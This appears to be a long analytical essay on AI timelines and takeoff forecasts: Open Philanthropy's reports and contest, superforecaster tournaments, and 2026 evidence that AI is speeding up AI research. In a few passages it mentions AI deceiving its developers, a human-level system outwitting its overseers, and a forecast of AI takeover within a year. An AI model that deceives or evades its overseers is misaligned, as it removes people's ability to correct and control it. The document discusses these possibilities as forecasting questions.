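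The confidential talk in 2018 is more troubling, because outsiders would have heard later dates in public than some advisers took seriously in private, and might have concluded that no serious person expected AI soon. One commenter wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they have to keep secret. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which doesn't reveal the text but can later be used to prove what someone wrote. Nobody in the discussion produced one. The story is also only about the date of AI, and doesn't show that anyone concealed a belief in sudden takeoff.

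Yudkowsky partly withdrew from the argument. He wrote that he had considered Open Philanthropy a lost cause and put no more effort into persuading it, because he expected his 2021 critique of Cotra to have no effect. If others felt the same way, critics could have stayed quiet because of the organisation's reputation, without anyone there intending it. But people close to Open Philanthropy did engage with his view of takeoff. Karnofsky replied to the critique that same month, and Christiano, Cotra and Shulman debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in long conversations that MIRI published.

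### What people believed before the reports

Toby Ord's 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute shows that early dates were respectable in at least one part of this community. The middle of the eight median dates was 2034. Ord wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that participants didn't see each other's curves, so they weren't copying each other during the exercise. MacAskill remembered a couple of leading AI safety researchers arguing at the time that AI might be only five years away. DeepMind's Go programs had also alarmed people.

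If Cotra's report crowded out these beliefs, the same people should have given later dates after 2020. Ord reported no second round of his exercise, so it can't show whether they did. It shows only that people in Oxford held such beliefs without support from Open Philanthropy's reports.

The spreadsheet version of Davidson's takeoff report dates from December 2021 at the latest, and the engineer who worked on the model recalled that Davidson spent the next year adding features, responding to feedback and testing the results. Because the report came out two months after ChatGPT, a cynic might suspect that Open Philanthropy had held back an alarming forecast until it became socially acceptable. The former CHAI researcher said that an organisation as dysfunctional as the cynic imagines could not have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy and polished the report in two months.

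Open Philanthropy was developing a forecast of a three-year takeoff while Yudkowsky and Christiano were still looking for a bet. This counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy suppressed predictions of rapid change. It is weaker evidence about sudden takeoff, because the forecast came from Davidson's model, which can't represent a jump.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that could change its staff's views on AI. The contest replaced a larger one started by the Future Fund, a foundation that closed after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Entrants could address either how likely AGI is by 2043 or, if AGI arrives by 2070, how likely people are to lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe as a result, and neither question was about takeoff speed.

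All the judges were Open Philanthropy employees. They put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%, and the chance of catastrophe at about 5% to 50%. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how much it changed their beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the judges picked six winners from 135 entries. Open Philanthropy awarded them $225,000 in total. Two of the winning essays are *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) and *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff).

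| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Financial markets don't expect advanced AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities |
| $37,500 | Wheaton | AI is very unlikely to deceive its developers by default |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | Comparable cases suggest a 5% to 60% chance that AGI takes control of humanity's resources |
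| $25,000 | Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Bates | Accounting for uncertainty in the estimates makes catastrophe look less likely |

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run a large forecasting tournament in 2022. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. The results also implied that AI was less of a threat than Open Philanthropy thought.

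Yudkowsky complained that the contest had predictably given all its money to people arguing for later AI or lower risk. He called these essays "two Stalins" critiques, meaning criticism that tells a ruler to go further in the direction he already prefers. He was mostly right about the direction of the essays, except for Freitas-Groff's, whose average estimate was about 16% to 26%, well within the judges' own range.

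Schukraft wrote that the judges didn't endorse every argument and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. A different panel might reasonably have chosen other winners, and he warned researchers not to treat the prizes as a guide to the organisation's tastes. In the comments, he said the essays hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He also wasn't surprised that the best challenges came from people more sceptical of AI risk than the judges.

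That last explanation isn't enough. An essay arguing for a 90% chance of catastrophe would challenge a panel with estimates of 5% to 50% at least as much as an essay arguing for 1% would. The important number is how many good essays argued in each direction, which the announcement doesn't give. If half were reassuring, judges who ignored direction would pick at least five reassuring winners out of six about 11% of the time, compared with about 66% of the time if four fifths were reassuring.

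The other side had some candidates, but the judges could only reward what people submitted. One commenter pointed to Marius Hobbhahn's essay, which argued that Cotra's method should give earlier dates and had received little discussion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had written a rebuttal of the essay about financial markets before that essay won. He hadn't thought to enter the rebuttal and later regretted not doing so.

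Thorstad argued that an outside panel would be more likely to find the truth. He said that a foundation running such a prize would ordinarily put only one or two of its own people on the panel. Schukraft shared his concern about groupthink, but replied that outsiders would struggle to judge what might change the staff's minds. Thorstad's proposal might not have helped Yudkowsky, though. Thorstad wanted judges more representative of the whole field, who would probably have been even less receptive to MIRI's view of takeoff.

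### A first prize for an argument against sudden takeoff

Pope's essay is the clearest case of Open Philanthropy rewarding one side of the takeoff dispute. A "sharp left turn" is a point when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many areas while its developers' safety methods stop working. People who expect one often cite human evolution, because our ancestors went from stone tools to civilisation in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

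Pope argued that this jump had a cause that doesn't apply to AI. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. A brain that makes two small adjustments a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes only one. Culture then let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers already put most of their computation into training a single large model, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

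Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible, because AI could speed up AI research or gather its own training data. He expected this to be less abrupt than the jump in human capabilities and to leave room for experiments. His view is close to Davidson's. It challenges a specific argument for sudden takeoff but doesn't rule out every route to one.

One commenter objected that human-level systems are special no matter how developers build them, because they can reflect on themselves and deceive people. A small, fairly gradual improvement in that range might let an AI outwit its overseers. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz argued that explaining one development in human history doesn't justify ignoring evolution altogether when forecasting AI.

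Stein-Perlman worried that readers would defer to Open Philanthropy's judgement and add the winning essays to reading lists. The prize also helped bring criticism, since Mowshowitz wrote his response after the announcement. The prize came in September 2023, so it can't explain why people moved towards gradualism in earlier years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Yudkowsky suspected the hired forecasters of pleasing Open Philanthropy. They were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, and he remembered them giving AI only a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He was probably thinking of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other.

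A commenter answered him with the tournament's forecasts for spending on the largest AI training run. The table compares these forecasts with Cotra's projections, calculated from her spending assumptions.

| Year | Cotra | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 million | $35 million | 7 |
| 2030 | About $5.7 billion | $100 million | 57 |
| 2050 | About $510 billion | $300 million | 1,700 |

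If the superforecasters had copied Open Philanthropy, their numbers should have been close to Cotra's, which had been public for two years. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reported that the superforecasters also differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs and algorithmic efficiency. The experts initially forecast much higher spending than the superforecasters did, but lowered their forecasts after discussion. Social pressure inside the tournament seems to have pushed people away from Cotra's view.

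Open Philanthropy didn't pay for the tournament either. It ran from June to October 2022, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* says that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. In December, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Forecasting Research Institute, worth $6.3 million over three years, for future research. The organisers might have hoped for such money during the tournament, but there is no sign that this hope affected the forecasters. Open Philanthropy did fund a separate set of forecasts about AI test results, and those were also far too low.

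The Olympiad forecast was low, though not quite as low as Yudkowsky remembered. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached that level in July 2025. Christiano, who was much closer to Open Philanthropy, had put the chance at 8%.

Yudkowsky suggested another explanation, that Open Philanthropy might have signalled that it wanted forecasters to disagree with it, but only by predicting later dates and lower risk. The commenter replied that the opposite was just as easy to argue, since forecasters with more alarming views would have made Open Philanthropy look moderate. No forecast could count against the theory if agreement is taken as deference and disagreement as the result of a hidden request. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying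 he should shift somewhat towards the view that the superforecasters were sincere and bad at predicting AI.

He also objected that people had cited the superforecasters' credentials to dismiss MIRI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so a good forecasting record was a poor reason to trust anyone's estimate of the danger.

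### Telling influence from agreement

Shared mistakes can be evidence of copying. Davidson followed Cotra's cautious assumption about algorithmic progress, and Epoch's GATE model kept her training requirement, so she clearly influenced both. But Kokotajlo replaced her numbers, and the superforecasters arrived at very different ones.

Belief in gradual takeoff leaves no comparable trace. Someone could reach it from Hanson's history of economic growth, Christiano's 2018 essay or the steady improvement of language models, without reading anything by Open Philanthropy. Christiano and Shulman also argued publicly for gradualism while advising the report writers. If Open Philanthropy and the wider field held similar views, both may have learned them from the same few people.

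A better test would be to ask the same people how likely they considered a sudden jump, once before 2020 and again a few years later. If those who depended on Open Philanthropy's money moved further towards gradualism than similar people who didn't depend on it, the funder's influence would be a more likely explanation. Ord's curves come closest to the first round of that survey, but they show the views of only eight people, and only on the date of AGI.

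Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, could answer part of the question from its own files. Counting how many of the 135 contest entries argued each way would show whether the judges favoured reassuring ones. Its rejected grant applications would show whether people who expected a sudden takeoff had less success than others with equally strong proposals. The files wouldn't show how many people never applied because they assumed they would be rejected.

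## How have the forecasts held up?

Cotra's median date of about 2050 now looks much too late, and Davidson's of 2043 probably does too. Cotra and Davidson both foresaw the enormous growth in spending on AI computing. Their biggest mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure has been about 200%. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI research, as Davidson expected, but this evidence is much more useful for predicting when advanced AI will arrive than how suddenly.

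### Spending, chips and algorithms

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Scott Alexander compared the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. He drew on the work of John Crox, who had re-run Davidson's takeoff model with newer numbers in 2025. The table shows Cotra's assumptions beside the later data.

| Quantity | Cotra's assumption, growth per year | Later data, growth per year |
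|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 4-fold until 2025, then 1.4-fold | About 2.5-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Length of the largest run | No change | Some growth |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | About 3-fold |

Cotra predicted spending well. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, and Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that year, cost about $400 million to train. The superforecasters had expected far less. Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for companies running their chips for longer on each model, but this omission was small compared with the error about algorithms.

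Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Crox puts the forecast at about 2.5-fold and actual growth at about 12-fold. Alexander and Crox agree closely about algorithms, so their figures differ mainly because of physical computing power. The forecasts imply that physical computing power grows 2.8-fold a year in Alexander's version and 2-fold in Crox's. Crox used the default settings of Davidson's online model, while Alexander gives one figure for both forecasters. For actual growth in physical computing power, Alexander has 3.6-fold and Crox about 4-fold. Alexander's figure may be lower because his numbers include companies' plans for the next few years.

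In the medium-horizon case of Cotra's model, effective compute grows about 7.4-fold a year until 2025 and about 2.6-fold a year afterwards, so a single growth rate doesn't describe the model very well. At her rate, effective compute would have grown 22,000-fold by 2025, compared with 140,000-fold at the rate Alexander gives, an error of less than one order of magnitude. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the years after 2025, when she expected spending to grow much more slowly.

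### Twelve orders of magnitude

Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, close to the 11.5 that Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires. Growth of 3.6-fold a year is 0.556 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap would take 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
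|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Crox's figure for Davidson's settings) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for both forecasts) | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold (the same, but with algorithms improving 3-fold) | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold (Alexander's figure for actual growth) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold (Crox's figure for actual growth) | 11 | 2031 |

Correcting the figure for algorithms moves the date from 2042 to 2033, and correcting everything else gains only one more year.

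The early dates depend on growth continuing at the same pace. If physical computing power keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, the largest training run in 2032 will use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Crox thought energy supplies might start to limit training runs at around 10²⁹ FLOP. He also doubted that spending could keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on its next data centres.

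Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress has turned out to be as far off as her rate. For the medium-horizon anchor, she allowed a thousandfold improvement over the whole century. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, they have improved 729-fold in six years.

### Why image recognition misled Cotra

Hernandez and Brown, Cotra's main source on algorithms, kept their target fixed at the performance of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found many of the large savings in compute. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent rate of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Cotra needed the rate for the hardest tasks AI could do, where researchers still had the most room to improve.

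Using her other sources would not have corrected the mistake. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year. She also cited software for a standard type of optimisation problem, which had halved its running time every 13 months over two decades, an improvement of 90% a year. A 2013 survey of six areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms each year requires halving the computation they need every seven and a half months, which is faster than any of these rates.

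If Cotra had used the 16-month figure instead of a slower rate, she would have closed only about 30% of the gap between her rate and the actual one, so the choice of benchmark contributed more to the error than her caution did.

The dependence on difficulty is also a problem for effective compute as a measure. Cotra and Davidson use one number at a time to represent algorithmic progress toward AGI, but if that number can vary tenfold with the task, nobody can be sure which value applies to AGI. The outside reviewer of Davidson's report raised a similar problem when comparing two types of network at different scales. Updating the number improves the forecasts but doesn't settle which value applies to AGI.

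### Crox's re-run

Crox's two main changes to Davidson's model were to replace its growth rates with Epoch's and to add an estimate of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already automate. The revised model gives a different date for full automation of the economy.

| Settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | About 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
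| Estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Three scenarios, ranging from 2026 to 2035 | Mean of 2030 |

Epoch's numbers alone moved the date only to late 2034, although Alexander attributes the 2030 result to them. The rest of the shift came from Crox's guess that existing AI could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He put the leading systems of 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and assumed, following Davidson, that going from automating 1% of tasks to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more. This implied that AGI needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's estimate.

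The evidence for this step is much weaker than the evidence for the growth rates. Crox could cite tests in which AI systems matched researchers who had worked for half an hour to four hours, but a test score doesn't measure what share of a job AI can do. He acknowledged that the forecast would change substantially if the true figure were 0.25% or 15%.

In the re-run, progress is also fairly slow before AGI and very fast afterwards. In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of it in 2028. Human researchers still do most of the important work until the last year or so, and overall progress barely speeds up until AI can automate more than 80% of research. Effective compute then grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, compared with five in the six years before. About three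 quarters of that two-year growth comes after full automation. Crox got this pattern from Davidson's equations, so it isn't independent evidence that takeoff will happen this way.

### AI's help with AI research in 2026

In February 2026 Alexander could still write that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have effects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a very different conclusion nine months later. METR's researchers had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees, as Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to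 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and says METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

A doubling in 2026 is earlier than Crox's version of the model predicts, since AI progress barely speeds up before 2028 in his central scenario. It also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

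Outsiders can't properly check the estimate. The public version relies on an index of test results, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other causes are also possible. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggested that an earlier burst of progress at Anthropic might have come from training an unusually large model, which would bring forward gains the company couldn't repeat. He doubted at the time that AI's help with research was the cause. METR's later assessment is stronger evidence because it had far better data.

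OpenAI has also reported uneven gains. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. It published more detailed results in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

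METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI's success rates don't show whether its overall progress has doubled too. A company can automate many tasks and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

METR measures the time horizons of models from several companies, meaning the length of tasks they can complete half the time. According to its January 2026 update, METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving quickly but were getting harder to measure. Cotra guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated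 AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

The pace of these gains is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

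### Has AI reached the 20% starting point?

Davidson expected AI research to reach the 20% mark before the rest of the economy, and at Anthropic it probably has.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much extra research labour it takes to double the pace of AI progress. If better algorithms and more chips each normally contribute half of progress, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for uncertainty, she put the initial requirement at four to nine times as much. She thought it had since risen to roughly ten times, because faster research uses up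 the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

Davidson's production function can convert this into a share of tasks. If AI does a fraction *x* of the work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *x*)³, so a tenfold rise requires AI to do at least 54% of the work. At the bottom of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives at least 27%, or slightly under 20% if AI caused only 60% of the speed-up. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that AI takes over whole tasks, whereas it might help a little with every task and take over few of them. Cotra also hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

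There is less reason to think that AI has reached 20% in the economy as a whole, because the 2026 measurements mainly cover software and AI research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. AI did worse in METR's tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

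Davidson's definition counts what AI could do after a year of determined engineering, so modest use today doesn't prove that the economy is below 20%. Nobody has shown that it has reached 20%, either. The model reaches 20% in 2036 with Davidson's original settings and in 2026 with Crox's. Even if the economy took until 2028, Crox's date would be off by two years, compared with eight for Davidson's.

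### How the critics did

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. As Alexander reads him, Yudkowsky argued that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. Deep learning did pay off quickly, so his conclusion was correct, but his doubts about scaling up GPT were wrong. Without a median year from him, we can't say how close he came.

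People disagree about whether the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has also arrived. Since 2024, developers have built reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons* finds that time horizons, the length of tasks AI can handle, grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. After two years at the faster rate, AI can handle tasks about 11 times longer than the old trend would have predicted. Cotra's model doesn't track thinking time, so reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned forecasters they would miss.

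Alexander thinks reasoning models fall short of the paradigm shift Yudkowsky meant. He compares a real paradigm shift to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 at any price, and thinks reasoning models were too small a change to have caused much of Cotra's error. The record from 2025 mostly supports him. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that time horizons were growing about 50% faster than their historical rate, but saw no very large jumps despite much more of the training used for reasoning models. Reasoning models sped up progress, but the gains arrived over a series of releases.

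Nostalgebraist was wrong to treat Moore's law as the crucial assumption, but right that the forecast for algorithms had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, may have been the most accurate critic. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also argued that she was overconfident because she had given each trend a single value. According to Alexander, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

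The biological anchors are still largely untested. Alexander argues that METR's results rule out the shortest horizons, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and it isn't yet AGI. He also thinks horizons of years are unlikely, since organisations can divide most long projects among people who each work on them for less than a year. The choice of anchor barely affects the forecast, so the arrival of AGI around 2030 would be stronger evidence for the trends in computing and algorithms than for Cotra's estimate of what a brain can do.

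### Early dates and sudden jumps

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson separated two conclusions that people were drawing from METR's work at Anthropic. He updated strongly towards earlier dates, because AI was better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. But he thought an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI has automated AI research, was only moderately more likely than before. An explosion requires several conditions to hold together, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

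| Link in the chain | Davidson's view after METR's report |
|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour produces more research, with the same chips | Stronger, but a shortage of chips could still limit it |
| More research produces better AI | Slightly stronger |

Some economists had argued that extra labour would achieve very little without a matching increase in chips for experiments. Davidson thought a doubling of progress ruled out the strongest versions of this view. He found it more plausible that chips would become the constraint later, and he was still unsure whether an explosion would happen. Even without one, he expected automated research to make progress two to three times faster, which he thought the world couldn't handle.

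Cotra was more alarmed. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent this, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Christiano, the leading gradualist in the original dispute, has also become very worried. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Both forecasts could come true without a sudden jump, if AI improves continuously at a rapidly increasing rate.

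AI progress since 2020 has followed measurable trends with occasional changes of pace, which favours gradualism. But Yudkowsky expected the leap to come once AI was good enough at designing AI, and that stage may only just have begun. Christiano predicted years of smooth progress before that stage, and such progress is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view.

Progress may also look much less smooth from outside the companies. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up with the release of Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Warnings can come late even to people with access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models had posed a low catastrophic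 risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.
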